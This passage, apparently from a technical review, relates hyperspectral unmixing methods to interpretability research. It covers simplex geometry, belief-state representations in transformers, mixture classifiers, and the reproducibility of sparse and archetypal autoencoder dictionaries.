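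### Autoencoders and scenes without pure pixels

The linear mixing model fixes the form of an unmixing autoencoder's decoder but not its encoder. Palsson and colleagues compared shallow and deep encoders, several activation functions and three training losses, running each combination 50 times. Deeper encoders helped only slightly. The choice of loss mattered more. Two losses that ignore brightness, one of them the spectral angle, gave significantly better results than squared error. Squared error treats bright and dim versions of the same material as different, which is a drawback in a scene with shade.

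A flexible encoder doesn't make up for missing pure pixels, because the loss still measures only reconstruction error. Rasti and colleagues therefore added a geometric penalty to their network, MiSiCNet. They call it a minimum-volume term, but it measures the sum of the squared distances from the endmembers to the average pixel. The penalty pulls the endmembers inwards, while the reconstruction loss keeps them around the data. The network also uses neighbouring pixels to estimate each pixel's abundances.

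MiSiCNet was tested on two simulated scenes with six materials and no pure pixels. In the harder scene, at a moderate noise level, its estimated spectra differed from the true ones by an average angle of 0.6°, compared with 8.2° for vertex component analysis. Its abundance error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 21.6. Because the true materials were known, this is good evidence that the network can recover materials that never occur alone.

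But a geometric penalty doesn't guarantee success. An older factorization method with the same kind of penalty had an angle of 2.5° at the highest noise level and 24° at the lowest. Rasti and colleagues suspect the cause is its automatic rule for choosing the penalty's weight. For MiSiCNet, they set the weight by hand, to 0.1 and 0.3 on the simulated scenes and 100 on the real ones. A researcher with an unfamiliar scene has no known answer to guide this choice. A heavier penalty also pulls the endmembers further inward, which may help them match references picked from inside the data.

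Even with the right weight, the penalty can select the wrong answer, as it does in the six-pixel scene where the largest share is 60%.

The results on real scenes are mixed. On Samson, a small image of soil, trees and water, MiSiCNet's abundance error was 2.4 points, compared with 11.6 for the next best method. But its spectra were off by an average of 8.2°, compared with 4.6° for that method, mainly because its water spectrum was off by 21°. Water is dark, so a small absolute error in its spectrum can produce a large angular error.

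Random starting points are another problem. Tao, Koirala and colleagues, in *A Spectral-Spatial Attention Network for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, point out that vertex component analysis returns different endmembers on each run, and that networks which use them as starting weights inherit this randomness. SAEs trained from different random weights disagree in a similar way.

### One material with many spectra

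The same material can look different across one image, partly because the atmosphere varies. *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* separates two other causes, changes in illumination and changes in the material itself, such as its chemical composition. *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (2020) warns that ignoring this variation spreads errors through the whole analysis, because a wrong spectrum leads to wrong abundances.

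The usual remedy is to give each pixel n its own endmember matrix:

xₙ = Aₙsₙ + noise

The models differ in how they limit Aₙ. The simplest multiplies each material's spectrum by one brightness factor per pixel, and a more flexible version uses a separate factor for each band. *Hyperspectral Unmixing with Spectral Variability Using a Perturbed Linear Mixing Model* (Thouvenin, Dobigeon and Tourneret, 2015) instead treats each material's spectrum in a pixel as a reference spectrum plus a small correction. Brezini and colleagues split the correction into an upward and a downward part and penalize both.

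If a model gives every band its own factor and doesn't restrict those factors, every material fits every pixel perfectly. The pixel at (35, 50) in the invented scene could be pure soil whose red reflectance has fallen by 30%, but it could equally be grass or water with suitable factors.

Brezini and colleagues compared unmixing models on a real image of a stadium in Houston surrounded by vegetation, asphalt and concrete. The model with a factor for every band had an average angle of 0.1° between the original and rebuilt pixels, compared with 1.5° and 1.7° for their own two algorithms. Yet it had more trouble separating asphalt from concrete. They caution that wrong spectra and wrong abundances can still multiply to give the right pixels. They judged the separation by eye against a colour image, so the comparison gives only modest support for their own model.

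They also built test images from spectra that other researchers had measured on solar panels, roof tiles and grass, so the correct answers were known. At the highest noise level, the model that allows only brightness changes estimated spectra that were 8.7° from the true ones, and one of their algorithms reduced this error to 6.5°. That algorithm didn't improve the abundance estimates, which were off by 11.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the brightness-only model.

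A better starting point helped every method. Brezini and colleagues ran vertex component analysis on many random parts of the image, clustered the resulting spectra by angle and started from the cluster averages. The angle for the brightness-only model fell from 8.7° to 7.3°, and the angles for the other five methods fell too. The procedure needs enough pure pixels to supply the variants.

The counterpart in a network is a concept whose direction depends on context. The direction for "bank" might differ between legal and financial texts even when the meaning is the same. An SAE's atoms are fixed, so it must either represent such a concept with one average atom, which leaves some error, or use several atoms. Researchers could cluster atoms from repeated runs, as Brezini and colleagues cluster spectra, but they couldn't tell from similarity alone whether two atoms are variants of one concept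 or represent two related concepts.

### Geometry with changing ingredients

Mirauta, Gusev and colleagues (2026), in *Robust blind unmixing*, try to handle variation without a specific model of its cause. They allow every sample to have its own version of each ingredient, require these versions to reproduce the sample exactly, and look for the solution in which the versions of each ingredient are most alike. The quantity to minimize is

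Σ (over samples j) Σ (over ingredients i) aᵢⱼ · d(bᵢ, bᵢⱼ)²

where bᵢ is the typical form of ingredient i, bᵢⱼ is its version in sample j, aᵢⱼ is its share, and d is a distance. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It averages the versions to update each typical form, then splits every sample again into versions as close as possible to the typical forms. Neither step can increase the total, but the process may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

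The choice of distance matters in X-ray diffraction, where a change in temperature can shift a narrow peak sideways. Once the old and new peaks no longer overlap, a distance that compares the patterns point by point stays the same however far the peak moves. Mirauta and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which keeps growing with the shift because it measures the least effort needed to move one pattern's mass into the shape of the other. They prove that the versions of each ingredient form their own cluster if the variation is small enough compared with the differences between ingredients.

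This rule doesn't remove the basic ambiguity of unmixing. If the ingredients don't vary, any simplex that encloses the data can reproduce every sample using the same version of each ingredient, so its total is zero. The true triangle and the inflated one in the invented scene therefore have the same total. The method addresses variation, but it still needs another condition, such as pure samples or minimum volume, to determine the size of the simplex.

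The Wasserstein distance doesn't transfer directly to activations either. Wavelengths have a natural order, so a spectrum can shift sideways, but an activation's coordinates have no such order. The general version of the method accepts other distances, but researchers would have to find one that is small between versions of a concept and large between different concepts.

### Light that meets several materials

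When light bounces from a tree to the soil and then to the camera, both materials absorb part of it. Mirauta and colleagues describe bilinear models, which represent this by multiplying the two materials' spectra band by band. One common version adds this product for each pair of materials, weighted by the product of their abundances.

Suppose a pixel in the invented scene is half soil and half grass. Linear mixing puts it at (35, 65). Soil reflects 50% of the light in both bands and grass reflects 20% and 80%, so 10% and 40% of the light that bounces off both is reflected. Adding a quarter of this moves the pixel to (37.5, 75), outside the true triangle. Even if the three true spectra are known, linear unmixing with the usual constraints returns 37.5% soil and 62.5% grass. If the spectra are unknown, a method that encloses all the pixels has to move its corners outwards.

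A nonlinear decoder can fit such pixels, but Tao and colleagues point out that it can reconstruct them well and still get the endmembers or abundances wrong.

The counterpart in a network is an interaction between features, where the activation for two concepts together isn't the sum of their separate contributions. An SAE may represent the difference with an extra atom for the combination. Researchers can look for interactions more directly by writing four matched texts, with both concepts, only the first, only the second and neither. If the contributions add, then

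x(both) − x(first) − x(second) + x(neither) = 0

apart from other differences between the texts. A result far from zero would suggest that the additive model is wrong for that pair, or that the texts differ in some other way.

### Outliers and rare materials

Standard scenes are cleaner than the recordings they come from. Researchers usually remove 48 of Urban's 210 bands and 26 of Jasper Ridge's 224, because water vapour and other atmospheric effects make them blank or very noisy. *Effective Spectral Unmixing via Robust Representation and Learning-based Sparsity* (2014) keeps the bad bands to test a method that gives them less influence. Scores on the cleaned images don't show how well a method would work with the bad bands included. Language model activations pose a similar problem, because a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest and dominate a squared error.

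Individual pixels can also be outliers, as in the San Diego image, and a rare material looks much like an outlier. The part of Cuprite that researchers normally use has 47,500 pixels. A mineral that fills only one of them adds about 1/47,500 of its squared distance from the average pixel to the variance of the scene. That is a standard deviation of about 0.46% of the distance, so noise of 0.5% of the distance in each direction is enough to keep a method that counts dimensions from detecting the mineral.

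Methods that search for extreme pixels can find a mineral that appears in only one pixel, but they also find sunlight glinting off a roof. Gillis's robust version of successive projection would tend to discard both, because including either one barely reduces the error over the whole image. A surveyor could visit the location to find out whether the pixel shows a mineral or a glint.

SAE training has the same bias against rare features. A feature active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average loss, so the dictionary may have no atom for it. Researchers looking for such a feature can write many texts that activate it, whereas a surveyor can't add more of a rare mineral to the ground.

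### Evidence that only a network can provide

Researchers can't get a laboratory sample of a feature, as they can of kaolinite. But they can run a network on any input, record every layer and change the activations, which gives them kinds of evidence that a single image of a landscape can't provide.

Researchers can distinguish the true triangle in the invented scene from the inflated one by choosing the inputs, but not by pushing activations towards a corner. The inflated triangle assigns some of every ingredient to every sample. If researchers write a text that contains no trace of one concept, they have outside evidence that its share should be zero, which contradicts the inflated triangle. With enough varied texts lacking each concept, they could locate every side of the true triangle, even if no text contained a single concept alone.

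This evidence depends on the assumption that a network doesn't represent concepts its input text never mentions. But it may represent such a concept anyway, for example because it predicts that the concept will come up in the next sentence. A surveyor who digs up bare soil knows that the sample contains no grass, but a researcher who leaves a word out of a text can't be as sure that the network doesn't represent the concept.

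## Experiments on networks whose simplex is known in advance

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing training data for which theory predicts the simplex a network should contain. They can then score a recovered simplex against the predicted one. Some experiments use small transformers that predict the output of a random process, and others use classifiers that learn to tell mixed datasets apart.

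### Beliefs about hidden states

A hidden Markov model generates tokens while moving at random between states that an observer never sees. An observer who knows the model's rules can still calculate the probability of each state from the tokens so far. These probabilities form the belief state. They are nonnegative and sum to one, so the belief state is a point in a simplex with one corner for each hidden state.

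Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to either of the others with probability 5% each. It then emits the token that its new state favours with probability 85%, or either of the others with probability 7.5% each. The belief η changes with each new token x:

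η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of each move together with the emission of x.

Before any token arrives, an observer gives each state a probability of one third. If the first token is A, these probabilities become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. The process may then change state, so the probabilities become 77.3%, 11.4% and 11.4%. If the next token is B, the observer multiplies these by 7.5%, 85% and 7.5%, and divides the results by their sum.

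| Tokens so far | State 1 (favours A) | State 2 (favours B) | State 3 (favours C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |
| B, A | 59.3% | 35.5% | 5.2% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Ten As | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern inside the triangle, which gives researchers a detailed shape to look for.

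Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token. They used linear regression to fit an affine map from its final activations to the known beliefs. The average squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about two percentage points. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

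Mess3 is an easy case because its next-token probabilities are an affine function of the belief, so a network that predicts well has to compute something equivalent to the triangle. The RRXOR process is a harder test. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that shows whether they differ, and repeats. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

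For RRXOR, the regression failed on each layer alone but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that isn't needed to predict the next token. However, joining the layers also gives the regression more coordinates to fit with, and the shuffling test they describe used Mess3, not RRXOR.

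A network does not have to represent its beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

### How a transformer builds the triangle

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a one-layer transformer computes these beliefs. The experiments varied two settings of Mess3, the probability α of emitting the favoured token and the probability x of moving to each of the other states.

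With a vocabulary of three tokens, the attention head's value vectors formed three clusters, at the corners of a triangle. The corners of the head's convex hull were therefore nearly the same for every input, unlike those in a model with a large vocabulary. The attention weights depended mainly on how far back a token was, and shrank by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step.

Attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, whereas the exact update depends on the whole belief so far. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the summed corrections after a long run of As give state 1 a probability of 93%, but the correct probability is 82%. The activations after attention formed a different fractal, which the MLP block then transformed into the correct one. If x is above one third, the factor 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so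 the network needs a second head whose value vectors point the opposite way.

Piotrowski and colleagues displayed the activations with principal component analysis, which doesn't use the known beliefs, though they sometimes rotated the result slightly to match the theory. This is closer to blind discovery than regression is, but it finds the plane containing the triangle, not the triangle's corners. The plane may also be hard to identify. A triangle has two dimensions, but with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15 the first two components of the final activations explained only 77% of the variance, and the third explained another 21%.

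Longer training may not make the match exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps as Shai and colleagues used. The regression error fell roughly as a power law, but in one run that lasted 100 times as long, it later rose and began to level off. A finite transformer can't calculate the exact beliefs, so it may learn a slightly different representation.

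### Regression on known beliefs and blind discovery

In the main experiments, the researchers found the triangle by fitting a regression to the known target position of each activation. This shows that the activations encode the beliefs linearly. A blind method would have to find the plane, the number of corners and their positions without those targets.

Even with perfect activations, a blind method could return a triangle smaller than the true one. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, no sequence of tokens raises the belief in any state above 82%, with 9% for each of the others. Archetypal analysis and the smallest enclosing simplex would both place the corners at these purest beliefs, as in the earlier scene whose purest pixels are 80% one material. Their triangle would have 53% of the area of the true one. In the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used, the purest beliefs reach 98.9%, so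 the difference would be small.

The corners of the smaller triangle are the hidden states of a second process that gives every sequence of tokens exactly the same probability as the first, so the triangle isn't exactly wrong. At each step, the second process emits its current state's token with probability 44% and stays in that state. It emits each of the other two tokens with probability 28%: 13% in which it moves to that token's state, 13% in which it stays, and 2% in which it moves to the third state. In both processes, for example, an A follows an initial A 39.2% of the time.

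The training tokens give a network no information that favours one set of hidden states over the other. The two sets of beliefs are also related by an affine map, so a regression that recovers one can recover the other. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and they expect transformers to represent a minimal one. Both models here have three states, so minimality doesn't favour either one, and the "known" triangle depends partly on which model the researchers chose to describe the process.

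### Several hidden processes at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Each process had three latent dimensions. Tracking the five processes separately takes 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking every combination jointly.

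Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, and the five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, tracking the five parts separately lost information. The network still learned the compact arrangement early in training, but later used more dimensions if the noise was strong.

Three of the five processes were versions of Mess3, so this part of the representation is a sum of three triangles in nearly independent subspaces. Such a sum has only one decomposition, which is the favourable case for the Minkowski representation hypothesis. But the researchers again recovered each part by regression on known beliefs. To find the subspaces, they varied one process while holding the others fixed, which requires knowing the processes. They say that finding such subspaces without this knowledge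 will require new tools.

### Classifiers that tell mixed datasets apart

A classifier can also contain a simplex whose corners are classes it has never seen labelled. Suppose three datasets of equal size contain pictures of cats, dogs and horses in these proportions:

| | Cats | Dogs | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Dataset 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Dataset 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |

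A classifier learns to guess which of three datasets a picture came from. The best answer is 60%, 20% and 20% for a picture that is clearly a cat, and 20%, 60% and 20% for one that is clearly a dog, because nothing else about the picture indicates its source. If the picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the best answer is halfway between those two answers. Every ideal output therefore lies in a triangle whose corners are the best answers for the three hidden classes.

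*Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for K classes and M datasets. The corner for each class is its column in the table of proportions, divided by the column's sum. The proof requires that each class has the same distribution in every dataset and that the K columns are linearly independent, so M must be at least K.

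To identify the corners, researchers also assume pure samples, meaning that each class has some pictures that could not belong to any other class. This assumption is much easier to satisfy for pictures than for activations, since a picture only has to be unambiguous. Once researchers know the corners, they can calculate each picture's class probabilities and each dataset's class proportions.

The experiments used digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and galaxies (Galaxy10). The researchers made the mixtures from labelled images and used the labels afterwards to match corners to classes and score the results. They compared five ways of finding the simplex:

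- a fit to the finished classifier's outputs that constrains the table of proportions
- archetypal analysis of the same outputs, starting from those that look nearly pure
- archetypal analysis starting from the most extreme outputs
- a penalty during training that shapes the simplex
- a bottleneck, which makes the network describe each picture as a mixture of K learned corners

On the first three collections, each method's average accuracy was 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points below the accuracy of an oracle given the true proportions. The differences between methods were small compared with their uncertainty. Adding datasets improved accuracy more than changing the method. With ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy rose from 55% with ten datasets to about 65% with 30 or 50, almost as high as the oracle's.

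The table shows results for 10 galaxy classes and 20 datasets. For the first column of results, the researchers kept most of a pretrained network fixed, and for the second they retrained all of it.

| Method | Information it receives | Accuracy, mostly fixed | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Every label | 60.0% | 80.2% |
| Oracle simplex | True proportions | 48.4% | 66.1% |
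| Constrained fit | Source dataset only | 43.9% | 58.4% |
| Bottleneck | Source dataset only | 45.4% | 50.3% |
| Separate classifier for each dataset | Source dataset only | 42.3% | 47.6% |

Even with the true proportions, the retrained network is 14 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier, so a large part of the loss doesn't come from errors in finding the corners. Which of the two simplex methods does better depends on the network, though three runs per result are too few to separate them in the mostly fixed case.

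### When the corners are hard to find

Recovery fails when the datasets are too alike. If each of ten datasets has a different dominant class with a 40% share, and the other nine classes split the rest equally, the edges of the simplex are one third as long as with pure datasets. With a 20% share, they are one ninth as long, so the same classifier error does three times as much damage as at 40%. At 10%, all the corners coincide. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards chance as the datasets became more alike. Among the combinations they tested, five classes with five datasets was the most fragile, especially on CIFAR-10.

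Recovery can also fail if a class looks different in each dataset, perhaps because the datasets used different cameras. The corners may then represent the cameras rather than the classes. The bottleneck can also learn a simplex that is too large, like the inflated triangle in the invented scene. In one CIFAR-10 example, the outputs stayed well inside the simplex, away from the learned corners.

The researchers also tried to estimate the number of classes with two tests. In one, they chose the number with the lowest fitting error on held-out data. In the other, they compared the fit with fits to shuffled outputs as a null control. For Galaxy10, the held-out error gave too many classes, while the shuffled comparison gave the correct ten. For MNIST, both tests were reliable when there were as many datasets as classes. With more datasets than classes, the held-out error sometimes gave too many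 and the shuffled comparison slightly too few.

De la Fuente and Thaler (2026), in *Simplex Demixing*, independently applied the same geometry to jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in a collider. They simulated 14 mixtures of jets and chose seven corners because they expected seven types of jet from the physics. Five corners matched jets from down, up, strange and anti-strange quarks and from gluons. The other two, which should have matched anti-down and anti-up quarks, consisted largely of gluon jets.

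Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. Strange quarks made up only 1–3% of most mixtures, but 7–9% of two. Anti-up quarks never exceeded 4%, so their share varied too little to separate them clearly. The gluon corner also contained some quark jets. De la Fuente and Thaler attribute this to a lack of pure samples, since quarks can produce every kind of jet that gluons do, and more data wouldn't fix it.

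### What carries over to large models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a simplex and that simplex-fitting methods can recover one from imperfect outputs. They also set a minimum standard for blind methods, since a method that can't find three corners in a small transformer is unlikely to work on a large one. For this reason, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) first tests its search on a toy model with known geometry.

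Each simplex or part had few corners, usually three to ten, and the researchers generally knew how many to expect. The training task also gave them a reason to expect a simplex. For the mixture classifiers, that reason is a theorem about ideal outputs, which does not cover the hidden layers. A language model's outputs also lie in a simplex, but its corners are the vocabulary tokens, which researchers already know.

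The prediction about belief states concerns hidden layers, but nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for natural language, so regression on them isn't possible. As Shai and colleagues point out, the full belief simplex would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it. One way to do so would be to use separate small simplices in different subspaces. The experiment with five processes makes this plausible for large models, but its data consisted of separate parts, and nobody knows how far that is true of ordinary text.

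## Experiments with dictionaries confined to the convex hull of the data

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary trained model, so researchers often judge a dictionary by whether a second training run produces it again. SAEs do badly on this test. One proposed remedy, which draws on archetypal analysis, is to make every atom a weighted average of data points.

### How much retrained dictionaries differ

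Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one, using the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the decoder vectors and once for the encoder vectors, and counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the atoms were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

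Adding more runs increased the share of atoms with a counterpart only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these atoms looked meaningful, so an atom can be easy to interpret and still fail to reappear. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

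Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, and more in SAEs with a sparsity penalty than in TopK SAEs.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that TopK SAEs can be consistent. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on another layer of Pythia-160M, and the average cosine between paired atoms was 0.80. The conflict with the 42% is weaker than it seems, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement and reported an average rather than the share of atoms above a strict threshold. But they also found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with a penalty, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. Common features were much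 more consistent than rare ones, with average cosines from 0.96 for the most frequently active atoms to 0.51 for the rarest.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, an atom from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many atoms reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Removing the stable atoms damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable atoms. The unstable atoms tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words.

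The unstable atoms from different runs still occupied much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run learns a different set of atoms to describe a shared region. In their artificial data, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace of the true features but not the features themselves. This resembles the ambiguity W, limited to one part of activation space. However, the shared subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions. A random subspace that large would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length, so only overlap well above that level is evidence of a shared region.

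### Atoms built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to solve the problem by restricting where atoms can go. If each row of D is an atom, their dictionary is

D = WC

Each row of C is a point in activation space, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that sum to one, so every atom is a convex combination of the points in C. Training adjusts W and the encoder but not C.

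Ideally C would contain every activation, but a single pass through the ImageNet training images gives more than 250 million tokens for DINOv2. The researchers therefore used k-means to group nearby activations into 32,000 clusters and filled C with the cluster averages, called centroids. They also tried outlier detection, and searching for the corners of the data's hull after reducing the data to 10 dimensions, but k-means worked best.

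The relaxed version adds a small offset to each atom:

D = WC + Λ

No row of Λ may be longer than a chosen limit δ. When δ is zero, every atom stays inside the hull of the centroids. A larger δ allows atoms to move outside it.

Unlike the weights in archetypal analysis, the codes of an archetypal SAE can sum to any total. The directions of a dictionary's atoms from the origin therefore determine what it can express, and their lengths have no effect.

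### What the hull excludes

Whether the constraint rules out the true features depends on where the origin is. Suppose the purest pixels in the invented scene are again 80% one material, at (44, 50), (23, 71) and (23, 29). Measured from the origin at (0, 0), the true soil direction, (50, 50), lies about 4 degrees outside the cone of the data, so no atom in the hull can point that way. Here the constraint amounts to a pure-sample assumption. Using centroids as atoms makes it stricter, because averages of pixels lie further inside the hull.

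Subtracting the average pixel, (30, 50), from everything moves true soil to (20, 0) and the purest soil pixel to (14, 0). These vectors point in the same direction, so an atom in the hull can now represent soil correctly, although it is shorter than the true vector.

The same is true in higher dimensions. After centring, the average of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, is zero. If the centroids also span the whole space, they surround the origin, so their hull contains a short vector in every direction. The constraint therefore excludes no direction, and larger codes can make up for the shorter atoms.

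It isn't clear whether the data behind the published results were centred. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized every coordinate, which would include centring, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, examined the public code and found no such step. Without centring, the constraint can exclude true features that never occur in a pure enough form. If the data were centred, the constraint doesn't reduce the set of possible directions, so any benefit must come from how it changes training.

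The accompanying stability theorem gives no useful guarantee. It bounds the difference between two archetypal dictionaries of k atoms built from the same data by 2√k times the norm of the whole data matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a large dataset, this bound is far looser than the 2√k that already holds for any two ordinary dictionaries of k atoms of length one.

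### Stability on DINOv2

The main comparison used DINOv2 activations and dictionaries with 2,000 atoms. Stability here is the average cosine between paired atoms from different runs. Stable rank measures how widely the atoms' directions spread, and equals 1 if they are all parallel. Coherence is the largest cosine between any two atoms in the same dictionary.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank | Coherence |
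|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 | 0.728 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 | 0.838 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 | 0.973 |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 | 0.999 |
| Convex nonnegative factorization | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.7 | 0.999 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was about as stable as the two older factorization methods and reconstructed activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues see its low stable rank as a sign of useful structure. But a low stable rank could inflate the stability score, because atoms that all point in roughly the same direction will be similar across any two runs.

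A stable rank of 5.9 means that a single direction accounts for 17% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. Suppose the atoms have length one, all of them share this component in both runs, and the rest of each atom matches no better than in the TopK SAE. The score would then be 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.54, or about 0.62. By this rough estimate, the shared direction may raise the score, but it can't explain most of the increase to 0.927.

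The high coherence is more of a concern for the codes. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.973 are 13 degrees apart, and replacing one with the other changes the contribution by 23% of its length. The SAE's typical error is about 33% of an activation's typical distance from the average, so the encoder could often use either atom without much effect on the fit. The restricted isometry constant of such a dictionary is at least 0.973, close to the value of 1 at which the property fails.

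Coherence describes only the closest pair of atoms, so it doesn't show how many tokens have ambiguous codes. The stability score can't show this either, because it compares only dictionaries.

### The effect of a shared starting point

The stability may simply come from how the dictionaries are initialized. In the archetypal SAE's code, W starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts at a centroid, and the k-means step gives the same centroids every time. Brzozowski and Chung point out that two archetypal dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins, whereas the TopK SAEs in the comparison start from different random dictionaries.

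To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the hull, they trained ordinary TopK SAEs from the same centroids. They used DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, as in the public example, and activations from the middle of Pythia-160M, and centred both sets. The table gives their distances as average cosines.

| SAE and starting point | Stability, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Stability, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
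|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.567 | 57.3% | 0.800 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroids | 0.757 | 54.2% | 0.830 | 75.8% |
| TopK, centroids | 0.932 | 57.0% | 0.888 | 91.4% |

A TopK SAE initialized from centroids was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the data better. On the language model, the archetypal SAE was only 0.03 more stable than a randomly initialized TopK SAE, and it explained 18 percentage points less of the variance.

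They also tested whether the hull constraint makes runs with different starting points converge. They kept the same centroids but drew different random weights W and offsets for each run, then tracked the average distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other run. After 50 million tokens of training, the distance had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence in this experiment.

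Skipping the centring step can also make dictionaries look more stable than they are. The average cosine between two centroids was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia-160M before centring, and close to zero for both afterwards. Atoms that stay near uncentred centroids look alike partly because they all contain the average activation.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute the poorer reconstruction to the hull constraint. On centred data, however, the constraint still lets atoms point in any direction, so reconstruction may be poorer because such a dictionary is hard to train. An atom that starts at one centroid has to spread its weight over many other centroids before it can point in an arbitrary direction.

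The tests covered one class of image and one layer of one language model, with no search for better training settings, so the hull constraint could still help elsewhere. But the original comparison can't separate the constraint's effect from that of the starting point. A fixed starting point is still useful because it could give two laboratories similar dictionaries, but that similarity would not be evidence that the data determine the atoms.

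### Alignment with a classifier's directions

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries contain directions that image classifiers are known to use. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class and scores each class by the inner product of that vector with the activation. For each class, the researchers found the atom most closely aligned with its weight vector, then averaged these alignments.

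| Dictionary | ConvNeXt, 512 atoms | ConvNeXt, 32,000 atoms | ResNet50, 32,000 atoms | ViT, 32,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.313 | 0.294 |
| Archetypal, δ = 0 | 0.217 | 0.400 | 0.613 | 0.372 |
| Relaxed, δ = 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.385 | 0.608 | 0.410 |
| Relaxed, δ = 1 | 0.117 | 0.558 | 0.621 | 0.501 |

With 32,000 atoms, the archetypal dictionaries did much better than the TopK SAE on all three classifiers. On ConvNeXt, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, 32,000 random atoms would score about 0.09, so the TopK SAE's score was not far above chance.

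Some class directions may lie outside the hull, which could explain the jump from 0.400 to 0.558 on ConvNeXt. The other ConvNeXt results don't fit this explanation well. If the hull were the main obstacle, loosening the constraint should help more consistently, but loosening it to δ = 0.1 slightly lowered the score, and with 512 atoms the loosest dictionary scored lowest.

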